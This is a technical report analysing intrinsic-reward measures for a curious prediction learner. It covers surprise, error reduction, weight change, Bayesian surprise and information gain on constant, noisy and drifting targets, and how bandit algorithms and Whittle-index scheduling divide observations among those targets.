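(|δ₀| − |δ₁|) + (|δ₁| − |δ₂|) + … + (|δₖ₋₁| − |δₖ|) = |δ₀| − |δₖ|, with k = K in the last terms

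A sum of this kind telescopes, so the total depends only on the first and last errors, and the average reward tends to zero for every target. A constant whose initial prediction is off by 50 gives a total reward of 50, however quickly the predictor learns it. A distractor whose initial prediction equals its true mean gives a total of about zero. A drifter gives slightly less than zero, because its error starts near zero and then grows to its steady level.

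The noisy TV no longer attracts the learner, but the drifter does not become more attractive. Each visit to a distractor typically gives a reward about 0.9 above or below zero, so the behaviour learner's rewards fluctuate widely around an average that gives no information about which target to observe.

Taking the absolute value of the whole difference stops rises and falls in error from cancelling, so noise is rewarded again. At α = 0.25, the average reward is about 0.70 for the distractor and 0.22 for the drifter, a ratio of about three to one, compared with about two to one under absolute error. Rewarding only the falls gives exactly half of each average.

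### The difference between two windowed averages

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner reduced the noise by comparing averages of many errors. Linke and colleagues implement their idea as the "error derivative":

| (1/(η+1)) Σⱼ δ²ₜ₋ⱼ₋τ − (1/(η+1)) Σⱼ δ²ₜ₋ⱼ |

Here j runs from 0 to η, and t counts observations of the target. Each window holds η + 1 squared errors, and the older window ends τ observations before the newer one. The windows share η + 1 − τ errors, so a larger τ means less overlap, although Linke and colleagues describe τ as the amount of overlap.

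The errors shared by the two windows cancel, so the reward is the difference between the sum of the τ latest squared errors and the sum of the τ squared errors just before the newer window, divided by η + 1. With η = 1000 and τ = 100, it compares the latest 100 errors with 100 errors from about a thousand observations earlier. The long gap gives slow learning time to affect the errors, and averaging keeps chance fluctuations small. On a distractor with α = 0.25, these settings give a reward of about 0.018.

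The drifter yields even less reward, about 0.007, if the system observes it at every step. Its predictor keeps adjusting, but its error stays at the same level, so neither average is systematically larger than the other. The rewards from the drifter and the distractor both come from chance variation in the errors, and the distractor's reward is larger because its errors vary more. The order can reverse when the predictor is so slow that the drifter's errors become large and wander for long periods. The system then prefers the drifter but predicts it poorly.

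The outer absolute-value bars are an addition to the original measure, which Ady describes as a decrease in error and which therefore has a sign. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the comparison, tested the signed formula and an "absolute error derivative" separately. The signed formula performed poorly, and the 2020 version keeps the absolute one under the name "error derivative". The "error derivative" in the 2020 results therefore rewards worsening predictions as much as improving ones.

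The signed version still telescopes with averaging. Over a long run, its rewards add up to the sum of the first τ window averages minus the sum of the last τ, which is bounded.

### Targets that move between visits

A signed improvement reward relies on the predictor being able to keep improving, which is a reasonable assumption on fixed targets. The expected error falls with each observation, so the reward is positive on average while there is something to learn and fades when there is not. Noise can still hide the improvement. For a predictor that averages all its samples, the tenth sample of a distractor lowers the expected squared error by about 0.01, while a single difference of squared errors fluctuates by about 2. On fixed targets, a long enough window will average out this noise.

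On a moving target, the error grows while the system observes something else. Suppose the system has followed the drifter at α = 0.25, with an average absolute error of 0.38, and then ignores it for 40 steps. On the next visit the error averages about 1.6, and the signed reward is −1.2. If the system stays, its next rewards are about 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and they eventually offset the full 1.2 penalty. But the behaviour learner receives the penalty first, for returning to the target when an observation was most useful.

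A jump in the target makes this more extreme. If the system knows a target exactly and the target then shifts by 10, the first observation afterwards gives a reward of −10, followed by 2.5, 1.9 and so on. A learner that lowers its preference after the −10 may not stay long enough to receive the positive rewards. Linke and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their experiments, in which rewards that require improvement led to poorer behaviour on changing targets. They suggest measuring change with absolute values instead, but warn that a designer probably does not want to reward predictions for getting worse.

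Learning progress can nevertheless work in changing environments if it is measured differently. *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) modifies methods that explore an environment while building a model of it. One such method, R-MAX, treats its model of a situation as accurate once it has collected enough data there. If the environment changes later, the count of observations stays high, so nothing prompts R-MAX to explore that situation again. The paper replaces the count with estimates of the model's actual accuracy and progress. It measures progress by comparing the current model with one that leaves out the latest k observations, scoring both on the stored data. In experiments, this approach coped with environments that changed and with ones that violated the older methods' assumptions.

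Because both models face the same data, a change in the environment between visits does not automatically count as negative progress. An online learner doesn't store its data, so it cannot copy the method directly. It can, however, keep the previous estimate of each target alongside the current one and score both on the next sample c′:

(c′ − w_old)² − (c′ − w_new)²

The update did not use the new sample, so the spurious term 2ασ² disappears. In the steady state the average reward equals the true improvement ξ², which is zero for the distractor and 0.1 for the drifter. If the system visits the drifter only every m steps, the reward rises to mξ², so the longer the system stays away, the more it gains by returning. After a jump the reward is positive, because the update moves the estimate closer to the new mean.

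The 2020 comparison did not include a reward of this form, so the case for it is algebraic. It also has practical drawbacks. The reward for an observation arrives only at the next visit to the same target, which may be much later. At α = 0.25, individual rewards on a distractor scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.56, so a behaviour learner would need more than a hundred of them to distinguish a true average of 0 from the drifter's 0.1.

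## Rewards for change in weights and in beliefs

Surprise rewards and error-reduction rewards are both computed from prediction errors. Rewards for the amount of learning are computed from the change in the predictor itself, so they don't penalize the learner for returning to a target that has moved, as error-reduction rewards do. However, they can fail in a new way, because a predictor that keeps adjusting to noise keeps earning reward.

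### Weight change

The weight-change reward adds up the absolute changes that an update makes to a predictor's weights. A predictor with a single weight that follows the delta rule moves by αδ, so

weight change = |w_new − w_old| = α|δ|

Weight change is the absolute error multiplied by the step size. If every predictor has the same fixed step size, this scales all the rewards equally, so their order stays the same and a distractor is favoured over a drifter by the same ratio as under absolute error. With α = 0.25 for all predictors, the reward is 0.213 for a distractor and 0.095 for a drifter, the same as for error reduction scored on a single sample.

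Suppose each predictor has a suitable step size, 0.01 for the distractor and 0.5 for the drifter. The weight-change reward is then 0.008 for the distractor and 0.146 for the drifter, which is 18 times as much. Absolute error still ranks them in the wrong order, with 0.80 for the distractor and 0.29 for the drifter. Weight change here is the absolute error multiplied by the step size, so its resistance to noise depends entirely on how well the predictors set their step sizes.

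If the drifter's step size is already 0.5, the distractor gives less reward than the drifter once the distractor's step size falls below about 0.17. Autostep, which adapts each step size from the signs of the errors, needs at least 11 observations of the distractor to lower that step size from 0.5 to about 0.17 with the fastest setting tested, and usually many more.

A constant whose estimate starts 50 away from the truth yields a total reward of 50, the same as under error reduction. A distractor whose predictor takes a plain average yields about 0.8/n for its nth sample, so its total grows without limit, but very slowly. The 900 samples from the 100th to the 1,000th yield a total of about 1.8, which the drifter gives in 13 observations.

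Weight change is easy to confuse with the size of the gradient, which designers often use as a reward in neural networks. For the delta rule, the gradient of ½δ² has size |δ|, so a gradient reward is the absolute error without the step size that scales weight change. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, treat weight change as closest to one of their baselines, the squared length of the gradient, and find that noise degrades that baseline. Their result is evidence about weight change with one shared step size, but much weaker evidence about predictors that shrink their step size on noise.

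They also object that weight change measures how large the updates are and ignores whether successive updates share a direction. The formula does ignore direction, since an estimate that rises by 1 and then falls by 1 earns as much as one that rises by 2. But with Autostep, the direction of successive errors affects the reward through α, which falls when the signs alternate.

### Change in the step size

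If the step size matters this much, a designer might reward changes in it directly. Linke and colleagues included this reward, |α_old − α_new|, in their comparison, but only for predictors that adjust their own step size, because with a fixed step size the reward would always be zero.

Under Autostep's rules, the first observation of any target gives a reward of 0.5, because the step size drops from its starting value of 1 to the cap. After that the constant gives no reward, even if its estimate is still far off, because its step size stays at the cap. The distractor gives roughly another 0.5 in total as its step size falls towards zero. The drifter gives a little whenever its errors change sign, because its step size then dips below the cap and climbs back, but a single dip gives at most 0.048 at κ = 0.1. The reward thus measures how much a predictor is still learning about its own step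 size, so it stops once the step size is right, even if the target keeps drifting.

### Bayesian surprise

Write p(θ) for a Bayesian learner's beliefs about the unknown parameters θ (in the four-target task, the target's current mean) before it sees a sample c, and p(θ|c) for its beliefs afterwards. These are the prior and the posterior, and Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between them:

KL = ∫ p(θ|c) ln [p(θ|c) / p(θ)] dθ

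Bayesian surprise is zero only when the sample leaves the beliefs unchanged. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed it as a formal theory of surprise. They named its unit the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a hypothesis (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013, *Novelty or Surprise?*). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one wow is about 0.69 nats.

Despite its name, Bayesian surprise behaves differently from surprise rewards based on prediction error. Any single frame of television static is extremely improbable, but a learner that already knows the screen shows static learns almost nothing from it.

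For a Gaussian belief whose mean moves from m to m′ and whose variance shrinks from v to v′, the integral works out as

KL = ½ ln(v/v′) + (v′ + (m′ − m)²) / (2v) − ½

The formula printed in the 2020 study swaps the old and new variances in the standard formula and omits the factor of one half on the logarithm. If the variance falls from 1/100 to 1/101 and the mean does not move, the standard formula gives 0.000025. The printed one gives about −0.005 with a natural logarithm, which is impossible because a KL divergence can never be negative. The two formulas agree when the variance stays the same, but anyone who implements this reward should use the standard one.

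Most of the reward comes from the movement of the mean, so the reward varies a lot from sample to sample. For example, after 100 samples of a distractor with noise variance 1, the learner's belief variance is 0.01. If the next sample equals the current estimate, the reward is 0.000025 nats. If it differs by 3, the estimate moves by 0.03 and the reward is 0.044 nats.

### Information gain is the expected Bayesian surprise

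The learner can calculate the Bayesian surprise of a sample only after observing it, but it can calculate the average surprise in advance. This average is the information gain, the amount by which the observation should reduce the entropy (the uncertainty) of the learner's beliefs.

1. The learner expects sample c with probability density p(c) = ∫ p(c|θ) p(θ) dθ. Averaging the Bayesian surprise with these weights, and splitting the logarithm, gives ∫∫ p(c) p(θ|c) ln p(θ|c) dθ dc − ∫∫ p(c) p(θ|c) ln p(θ) dθ dc.
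2. The first integral is minus the average entropy of the beliefs after the observation, −E[H(θ|c)].
3. In the second integral, p(c) p(θ|c) is the joint density of c and θ. Integrating it over c leaves p(θ), so the integral equals ∫ p(θ) ln p(θ) dθ, which is −H(θ).
4. Subtracting gives H(θ) − E[H(θ|c)], the information gain.

Step 3 assumes that the samples follow the distribution the learner predicts. Linke and colleagues give a similar proof in which the samples follow the target's true distribution instead, so the integral returns the prior only if the learner's predictions match that distribution. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires the learner's prior to equal the true distribution of the environment's parameters.

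The Gaussian case has a very simple answer. Let P be the belief variance before the observation and σ² the noise variance. The Bayesian step size is α = P/(P + σ²), the variance shrinks to (1 − α)P, and the mean moves by a squared distance that averages αP. Putting these into the KL formula gives

information gain = −½ ln(1 − α) = ½ ln(1 + P/σ²)

So for a Bayesian learner the information gain depends only on the step size. After 100 samples of a distractor, P/σ² is 0.01 and the next sample gives about 0.005 nats. For a drifter observed at every step, with drift variance 0.1 and noise variance 0.01, the step size settles at 0.916. Each sample then gives about 1.24 nats, roughly 250 times as much as the distractor.

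If the noise variance is zero, α is 1 and the gain is infinite, because a noise-free sample fixes a continuous quantity to unlimited precision. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes the same problem for a reward based on the information that actions carry about later states, and suggests adding noise to keep the reward finite. In the four-target task, both the drifter and the constant are noise-free, so an exact information reward could not compare them.

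Linke and colleagues' predictors are not Bayesian, so they approximated the belief variance by dividing a running estimate of the target's variance by a decaying count of the observations. To avoid infinite values, they never let the result fall below 0.01. When the variance is at this floor before and after an update, the reward is exactly 50 times the squared weight change. A drifter with a step size of 0.5 then yields a reward of about 1.7 nats per observation. With a floor of 0.001 it would yield 17, so the size of the reward depends more on the designer's choice of floor than on anything the system has learned. The approximation is also very inaccurate for a target that jumps.

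### Surprisal is information gain plus noise

The surprisal of a sample is −ln p(c), which is large when the learner thought the sample unlikely. For a Gaussian prediction with fixed variance, it equals the squared error apart from constants, so it is the probabilistic form of the surprise reward. Surprisal is exactly the sum of a term that measures learning and a remainder that does not.

Bayes' rule says that p(θ|c)/p(θ) = p(c|θ)/p(c). Take logarithms, average both sides over the posterior, and rearrange:

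−ln p(c) = KL − E[ln p(c|θ)], with the average taken over p(θ|c)

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses this identity for single observations, with a hidden state in the place of θ. The last term measures how unlikely the sample still looks after the learner has updated. Elmoznino and colleagues prove the averaged version:

expected surprisal = information gain + entropy of the noise

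The entropy of the noise stays the same however much the learner knows. It is the logarithmic counterpart of the σ² term in E[δ²] = P + σ², and the two targets from the worked example show how much this term matters.

| Average per observation | Distractor after 100 samples | Drifter with noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change | 0.008 | 0.252 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.005 | 1.239 |
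| Entropy of the noise (nats) | 1.419 | −0.884 |
| Expected surprisal (nats) | 1.424 | 0.355 |

The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, as the drifter's is, and it depends on the quantity's units, whereas the information gain does not. Under surprisal, the distractor's reward is four times the next highest, though more than 99% of it is noise.

Because real learners are not exactly Bayesian, their expected surprisal has a third term, the KL divergence between the correct prediction and the learner's own. Elmoznino and colleagues note that surprisal therefore also over-rewards situations that the learner predicts badly, whatever the reason.

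They tested the rewards with sequence models pretrained to predict observations in many simulated environments. The code-breaking game Mastermind gives reliable feedback, so its noise entropy is zero and surprisal should equal information gain. A policy trained on surprisal did about as well there as one trained directly on the task. When they corrupted some of the feedback at random, the surprisal policy did worse than random guessing, while policies trained on two kinds of learning progress kept working. In another test, the policy chose where to sample an unknown function whose noise followed a checkerboard pattern. The surprisal reward rose during training, but the accuracy achievable from the policy's data fell. These results strongly support the decomposition, although the unknown quantities in all these environments stayed fixed for a whole episode, so none contained a drifter.

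The decomposition suggests estimating the noise and subtracting it from the surprise. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, argue that expected surprise minus its irreducible part is the right reward in both noisy and quiet surroundings. They compute this reward from an estimate of how often the system has met a situation, with a penalty for noise variance.

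Error reduction can also approximate information gain. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compare a model's error with a second network's estimate of the previous model's expected error. They prove that this reward rises with the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. The older method, which scores one sample before and after the update, approximates the gain less closely. Elmoznino and colleagues show that, in settings like the four-target task but with fixed targets, the logarithmic form of this older reward is on average at least as large as the information gain. For a Gaussian target the average reward is α/(1 + α) − ½ ln(1 − α²), which after 100 samples of a distractor is about 0.010 nats, twice the true gain. The excess shrinks toward zero along with the gain for a Bayesian learner, but it persists with a fixed step size.

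### Fixed parameters and passing states

So far, "information gain" has meant gain about θ, and the size of that gain depends heavily on what θ stands for. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. If θ is the face that comes up, every throw resolves six equally likely possibilities and yields ln 6, or 1.79 nats, so a system rewarded for this information could roll the die forever. If θ is the set of probabilities of the six faces, the gain per throw shrinks roughly as 5/(2n) after n throws, and a learner that already knows the die is fair gains nothing.

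The same ambiguity affects the distractor. Its samples scatter around zero with variance 1, but they would look the same if the target had no sampling noise and its mean jumped to a new random value at every step. A learner that assumes a fixed mean with sampling noise gains 0.005 nats from the 101st sample. A learner that assumes a jumping mean without noise gains an infinite amount, because it believes each sample reveals the exact current mean. Rewarding information gain therefore keeps a learner away from a noisy TV only if the learner's model already treats the TV's changing output as noise.

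A designer might therefore decide to reward only information about fixed parameters. That solves the problem of the die, but the reward for observing the drifter then fades even though its mean still has to be tracked. A learner that models the drifter correctly has only two fixed quantities to learn, the noise variance and the drift variance, and it can estimate both well after a few thousand observations.

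The task needs information about a state that lasts long enough to be useful. One such reward is the information that a sample carries about the target's mean at the next step. This reward is zero for the die and still 0.005 for the distractor. It is 0.33 nats for the drifter with noise variance 0.01 and 0.35 for a noise-free drifter, so drifting targets no longer need a floor, although the first look at a constant still does. Linke and colleagues did not test such a reward, and it needs a model of the drift, which their predictors lack.

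Even this version undervalues lasting knowledge. A system that maximises its total gain about current values would lose about 0.93 nats by leaving the drifter for one step, after allowing for the larger gain on its return. A second sample of a distractor gains it only ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, so it would sample each distractor only once. By the estimate from the mean squared error, each distractor should get about 700 samples in a run of 50,000 steps. The sample counts differ because information gain counts an improvement once, when it happens, while the error measure counts it at every remaining step. Random exploration by the behaviour learner can make up much of the shortfall, since the distractors need only a few per cent of the run.

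### How far weight change stands in for information gain

Linke and colleagues justify the weight-change reward by its connection with Bayesian surprise. If the belief about the mean is Gaussian and its variance stays fixed at v, then v′ = v, the logarithm vanishes, and the KL formula reduces to

KL = (w_new − w_old)² / (2v)

The learner then needs only the change in its estimate, not a probability distribution. This step relies on several assumptions, some of which fail in the task.

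A Bayesian learner's variance falls with every informative sample. Reducing information gain to weight change treats the variance as fixed, so it leaves out the reward for this narrowing. The omission is trivial for the distractor after 100 samples, where movement of the mean accounts for 99.5% of the information gain, but not for the drifter with noise variance 0.01, where it accounts for only 37%.

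The formula divides by 2v, where v is the variance, and the weight-change reward does not. This difference can be ignored when comparing targets only if v is the same for each. In the example v differs between targets. Just before an observation, it is 0.01 for the distractor and 0.109 for the drifter.

The study's reward uses the absolute change in the estimate, |Δw|, instead of its square. Linke and colleagues point out that a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, would lead to the absolute change. They give the divergence between two such beliefs of width b as |Δw|/b. The exact value is |Δw|/b + exp(−|Δw|/b) − 1, which is close to (Δw)²/(2b²) for small changes. The absolute change is therefore a reasonable approximation only when an update moves the estimate by several times b.

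For weight change to work as a reward, the learner has to update like a Bayesian, moving its estimate as far as the evidence warrants. A predictor with a fixed step size does not do this, and its weight change on a distractor reflects only its poorly set step size. Linke and colleagues propose weight change without proof, and say it remains an open theoretical question how approximations to a Bayesian learner affect the behaviour learner's ability to maximise information gain.

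In an example from Viteri and colleagues, a system acts differently depending on whether it is rewarded for absolute change or for information. Four fair coins are hidden, which makes sixteen possible worlds. One option reveals all four at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is the absolute change in the probabilities, the first option gives 1.875 and the second gives 1 per coin, 3 in total, so the system learns less by maximizing its reward. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, so it favors the full answer. Absolute changes add up along the path, so several small steps can add up to more than one large step that reaches the same beliefs or goes further. In the four-target task, each action reveals a single sample and the system cannot choose how finely to divide the evidence, so it has no direct way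 to exploit this.

There is a better argument for weight change in this task, and it does not involve information. Let P be the expected squared gap between the estimate and the true mean, and let the predictor update with any step size α. The expected squared weight change is α²(P + σ²). The update lowers the expected squared error by α(2 − α)P − α²σ². The difference between them is

squared weight change − error removed = 2α(P + σ²)(α − α_B)

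where α_B = P/(P + σ²) is the Bayesian step size. If the predictor uses α_B, its squared weight change equals, on average, exactly the squared error that the observation removed. That is the quantity the system is trying to reduce, in the right units, and the result holds for a drifting target as well as a fixed one. It does not require the variances to be equal or constant.

The formula also gives the effect of a poorly set step size on the reward. If the step size is too large, the reward is too high. For example, a distractor with α fixed at 0.25 gives a reward of 0.071 per observation although the predictions don't improve. If the step size is too small, the reward is too low. On the noise-free drifter the Bayesian step size is 1, but Autostep caps its step size at 0.5, so each observation reduces squared error by 0.1 and gives a reward of only 0.033.

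## Turning rewards into action choices

An intrinsic reward is a score for the observation the system has just made. The behaviour learner has to use these scores to choose what to observe next, and Linke and colleagues used bandit algorithms for this, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to find out which one pays best by playing them. Here each action is a machine and the intrinsic reward is its payout.

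Ordinary bandit methods assume that a machine's payouts follow a fixed distribution, so they gradually narrow their choice to the best machine. In the four-target task, the payouts change as the predictors learn and as neglected targets drift, and the learner receives a reward only for the action it takes. Settling on one action would be a mistake whenever two targets drift, because the error on the neglected one would keep growing.

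Theorists call such problems restless bandits. In *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems*, Dance and Silander (2017) explain that an action's state in a classical bandit changes only when the player chooses that action, while in a restless bandit it can also change when the player chooses others. A learned constant or distractor is classical in this sense because its estimate stays accurate while the system observes something else, whereas a drifter is restless because its estimate can become inaccurate during that time.

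Some bandit methods for changing rewards assume that rewards stay constant between occasional jumps, which does not fit a target that drifts. Linke and colleagues chose two algorithms that could keep trying every action. They argued that no choice does harm in this task, since every action yields a sample of some target. Their main conclusions held with both algorithms.

### The gradient bandit

The gradient bandit keeps a number H(a), called a preference, for each action a. All preferences start at zero. Each time step has four parts:

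1. The algorithm converts the preferences into probabilities with the softmax function, p(a) = e^H(a) / Σ e^H(b), where the sum runs over all actions b. It then draws an action at random with these probabilities.
2. It receives a reward r and compares it with r̄, a running average of the rewards from all actions.
3. It changes the preference of the chosen action a by λ(r − r̄)(1 − p(a)), and that of every other action b by −λ(r − r̄)p(b).
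4. It moves r̄ a little towards r.

The fraction λ is the bandit's step size, separate from the predictors' step size α. Suppose all four actions have probability 0.25, λ is 0.25, r̄ is 0.1, and observing the drifter gives a reward of 0.5. The drifter's preference then rises by 0.075 and the others fall by 0.025 each, which raises the drifter's probability to 0.269. In Linke and colleagues' journal version, the running average gives the first reward full weight, so its starting value of zero does not bias it.

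Averaging step 3 over all the actions that the algorithm might draw gives the expected change in a preference:

λ p(a) (q(a) − q̄)

Here q(a) is the average reward for action a, and q̄ is the average over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. The running average r̄ cancels out, so it affects only how much the preferences fluctuate. On average, the preferences stop moving when every action has the same average reward. Because of the factor p(a), the preference for a rarely chosen action changes slowly.

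### Dynamic Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each action's average reward. At every step it draws one value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with a low but uncertain estimate sometimes gets the highest draw, so the learner tries it again.

The dynamic version adds a step that widens the belief after every update, so that old rewards lose influence. Its inventors had specified it only for rewards of 0 or 1, and Linke and colleagues extended it to Gaussian rewards. For each action the algorithm keeps an estimated mean b, a count n and a spread v, and it proceeds as follows:

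1. For each action, it draws a variance s² from an inverse-gamma distribution (a standard belief about an unknown variance) with parameters n/2 and v. It then draws a mean from a Gaussian with mean b and variance s²/n.
2. It takes the action with the largest drawn mean and receives the reward r.
3. It updates the belief about that action: v ← v + (n/(n+1))·(r − b)²/2, then b ← (nb + r)/(n + 1), then n ← n + 1.
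4. It widens the same belief: v ← max((1 − λ)v, 0.01) and n ← (1 − λ)n.

The last step reduces the count, which makes the belief less certain but leaves b unchanged. The count can never settle above 1/λ, so b behaves like an average over roughly the last 1/λ rewards. The study tested values of λ from 1/256 to 1/4 for both algorithms.

Steps 3 and 4 apply only to the action just taken. If the system ignores a drifter for a thousand steps, its belief about the drifter's reward keeps the same mean and width, even though the reward for looking at it has grown. Whether the system looks again depends on how much its old beliefs overlap.

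### Where a reward-seeking learner settles

The 2020 study's experiments show which actions each reward led to. A short calculation, original to this report, shows where a well-functioning bandit should end up when several targets drift. The calculation is idealised and assumes noise-free drifters, predictors with a step size of 1, and a learner that chooses drifter i with a fixed probability pᵢ at each step, independently of its earlier choices.

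With a step size of 1, every observation makes the estimate exact, and every later step adds the drift variance ξ² to the expected squared error. The time since the last observation averages 1/p steps, so the mean squared error is

ξ²/p

In *Scheduling Policies for Minimizing Age of Information in Broadcast Wireless Networks*, Kadota, Sinha and colleagues (2018) proved the same formula for a base station that sends updates to randomly chosen clients, with each client's importance in place of ξ².

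The total error is the sum of ξᵢ²/pᵢ over the drifters, where ξᵢ is the standard deviation of drifter i's drift and pᵢ is the probability given to that drifter. Raising pᵢ slightly lowers the drifter's error at the rate ξᵢ²/pᵢ², and this rate must be the same for all drifters when the total error is at its minimum. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to ξᵢ.

If a gradient bandit maximises the squared weight change, the average reward is again ξ²/p, because an update with a step size of 1 closes the whole gap between the estimate and the target. The bandit settles where the rewards are equal, which makes p proportional to ξ², the variance of the drift. It therefore chooses the faster-drifting targets too often.

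For two drifters with drift variances 0.1 and 0.025, the best probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, which give errors of 0.15 and 0.075 and a total of 0.225. The bandit settles at 0.8 and 0.2, where both errors are 0.125 and the total is 0.25. Choosing each drifter half the time gives errors of 0.2 and 0.05, which also total 0.25. With N drifters, the bandit's balance and the even split both give a total error of N times the sum of the drift variances.

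The reward that Linke and colleagues tested, the absolute weight change, does slightly worse under the same assumptions. It balances when the learner chooses the faster drifter about 82% of the time, giving a total error of 0.26.

This kind of reward therefore helps by moving observations away from constant and noisy targets. In the four-target task, always observing the drifting target instead of choosing targets at random cuts that target's error from 0.4 to 0.1. Among drifting targets, the bandit divides its time no better than random choice would.

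### Weighting the reward by elapsed time

The squared weight change measures how much error an observation removed, but not how long that error would otherwise have lasted. Correcting the estimate of a slowly drifting target is worth more than the size of the correction suggests, because the correction stays useful for longer. If choices are random and a target is observed with probability p at each step, its next observation comes 1/p steps later on average. The value of an observation is therefore the error removed, ξ²/p, times 1/p, which gives the ξ²/p² that must be equal across targets at the optimum.

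The learner does not know when it will next observe the target, but it can count the steps m since it last observed it. If the reward is m times the squared weight change, its average is ξ²(2 − p)/p². The bandit then settles at choosing the two drifters about 64% and 36% of the time, and the total error is 0.2255, almost the minimum. Multiplying by m + 1 instead gives an average of exactly 2ξ²/p², so the bandit settles at the best probabilities for any set of noise-free drifters.

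This correction has two drawbacks. First, the rewards become much more variable. When the multiplier is m, an observation after 20 steps gives on average 400 times the reward of one after a single step. Second, residual noise has a larger effect. If a distractor's step size has stopped falling at 0.01, its squared weight change averages about 0.0001, however long it has gone unobserved. A single drifter of variance 0.1 always gives an average reward of at least 0.1, so under the plain reward the distractor's share of the observations shrinks towards zero. Under the reward multiplied by m, the distractor's reward grows the longer it goes unobserved, and its share settles at about 0.1%. The 2020 study did not test such a reward.

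### Proved results for fixed targets

Statisticians solved a closely related problem for targets that do not move. If a target has noise variance σ² and the learner averages n samples, the average has an expected squared error of σ²/n. *Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Antos, Grover and Szepesvári, 2009) uses the example of a factory that inspects products from several machines and wants to know every machine's average quality equally well. The factory does best by sampling each machine in proportion to its variance.

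This rule minimises the largest error among the targets. Linke and colleagues cite it as the optimal behaviour for fixed targets, although their own measure averages the errors. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2023), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, derived the best way to divide samples among targets for a family of objectives that runs from the summed error to the worst error. Sampling each target in proportion to σ minimises the sum, and sampling in proportion to σ² minimises the worst error. With 100 samples and two targets whose standard deviations are 1 and 3, the σ² rule takes 10 and 90 samples, for a summed error of 0.2, while the σ rule takes 25 and 75, for a summed error of 0.16.

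The algebra is the same as for the drifters, with ξ in place of σ. The bandit's balance makes all the errors equal, which minimises the largest error rather than the average. A designer who cares most about the worst prediction, such as that for a robot's least accurate sensor, may prefer this balance.

These rules need the variances, which the learner must estimate as it goes. Antos and colleagues explain why always sampling the target with the largest estimated error can fail. If the first few samples of a noisy target happen to lie close together, the algorithm underestimates that target's variance, stops sampling it, and never corrects the estimate. Their algorithm therefore samples any target that has had fewer than about √t samples by step t, or about 224 samples by step 50,000. Its worst error exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks as t^(−3/2), apart from logarithmic factors.

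Aznag and colleagues replace the forced samples with an upper confidence bound, which is an estimate of σ plus a margin that is large when there are few samples. They prove that no algorithm can beat the t^(−3/2) rate for the worst error, and that the excess shrinks faster for the summed error, as t^(−2). The summed error is flat around its minimum, so small mistakes in the shares add very little to it. The same is true of the drifters, where a share two percentage points from the best one raised the total only from 0.225 to 0.2255.

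Most of this work evaluates the estimates only once, when the samples run out. *Greedy Resource Allocation for Online Estimation of Independent Bernoulli Processes* (2026) is closer to the 2020 study because it counts the error at every time step while the learner estimates the biases of several coins. Those biases do not change, so this setting also has no drifters.

### Proved results for drifting targets

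Engineers who schedule sensor readings and wireless updates face a restless bandit, a version of the problem in which the options keep changing even when nobody observes them. Dance and Silander's motivating example was a city that wanted to monitor parking on many streets with a few portable cameras. Finding even an approximately optimal rule for a restless bandit is PSPACE-hard in general, so researchers don't expect an efficient method to exist. Observing random walks is an easier special case. Dance and Silander proved that if each observation of a single noisy random walk incurs a penalty, the best rule is to observe whenever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

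Their result also justifies observing, at each step, whichever of several random walks has the highest Whittle index. *Scheduling Kalman Filters in Continuous Time* (2008) describes this index as the "measurement tax" at which measuring a walk and leaving it alone are equally good.

For a noise-free drifter the index follows from a few lines of algebra. Observing it every m steps leaves an average error of ξ²(m + 1)/2, and a fee F per observation costs F/m per step. Waiting one step longer adds ξ²/2 to the average error and saves F/(m(m + 1)) in fees. The two are equal when

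F = ξ² m(m + 1)/2

When the last observation was m steps ago, the Whittle index is exactly half the average reward for a squared weight change, multiplied by m + 1. A single reward multiplied by m + 1 is therefore a noisy measurement of the index, up to a factor of two.

For the two drifters in the example, the index rule repeats the cycle fast, fast, slow. Its total error is 0.183, compared with 0.225 for the best random choice. Tripathi and Modiano (2019), in *A Whittle Index Approach to Minimizing Functions of Age of Information*, proved that the rule is exactly optimal for two sources when every observation succeeds. The table compares ways of dividing time between the two drifters.

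| Way of choosing | Share of the faster drifter | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, absolute weight change | 82% | 0.262 |
| Bandit, squared weight change | 80% | 0.250 |
| Random, even | 50% | 0.250 |
| Bandit, squared weight change × m | 64% | 0.2255 |
| Random, best shares | 67% | 0.225 |
| Strict alternation | 50% | 0.1875 |
| Whittle index (fast, fast, slow) | 67% | 0.183 |

Strict alternation beats every random rule, even though it uses no knowledge of the drift. Random choices sometimes leave a target unobserved for a long stretch, which does more harm than slightly wrong shares do. A gradient bandit always has this problem because its softmax draws a fresh action at each step, regardless of the time since each target's last observation. Kadota and colleagues proved that random choice with the best shares stays within a factor of two of any schedule. In their simulations, the Whittle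 rule and a similar rule ranking clients by weight × m(m + 2) came close to the optimum.

These schedulers use each source's drift rate, which the online learner isn't given. The learner could estimate ξ² for a noise-free target by averaging the squared weight change divided by m, which requires storing two numbers per target. For a noisy target, sampling noise would inflate this estimate, so the learner would have to subtract the noise first.

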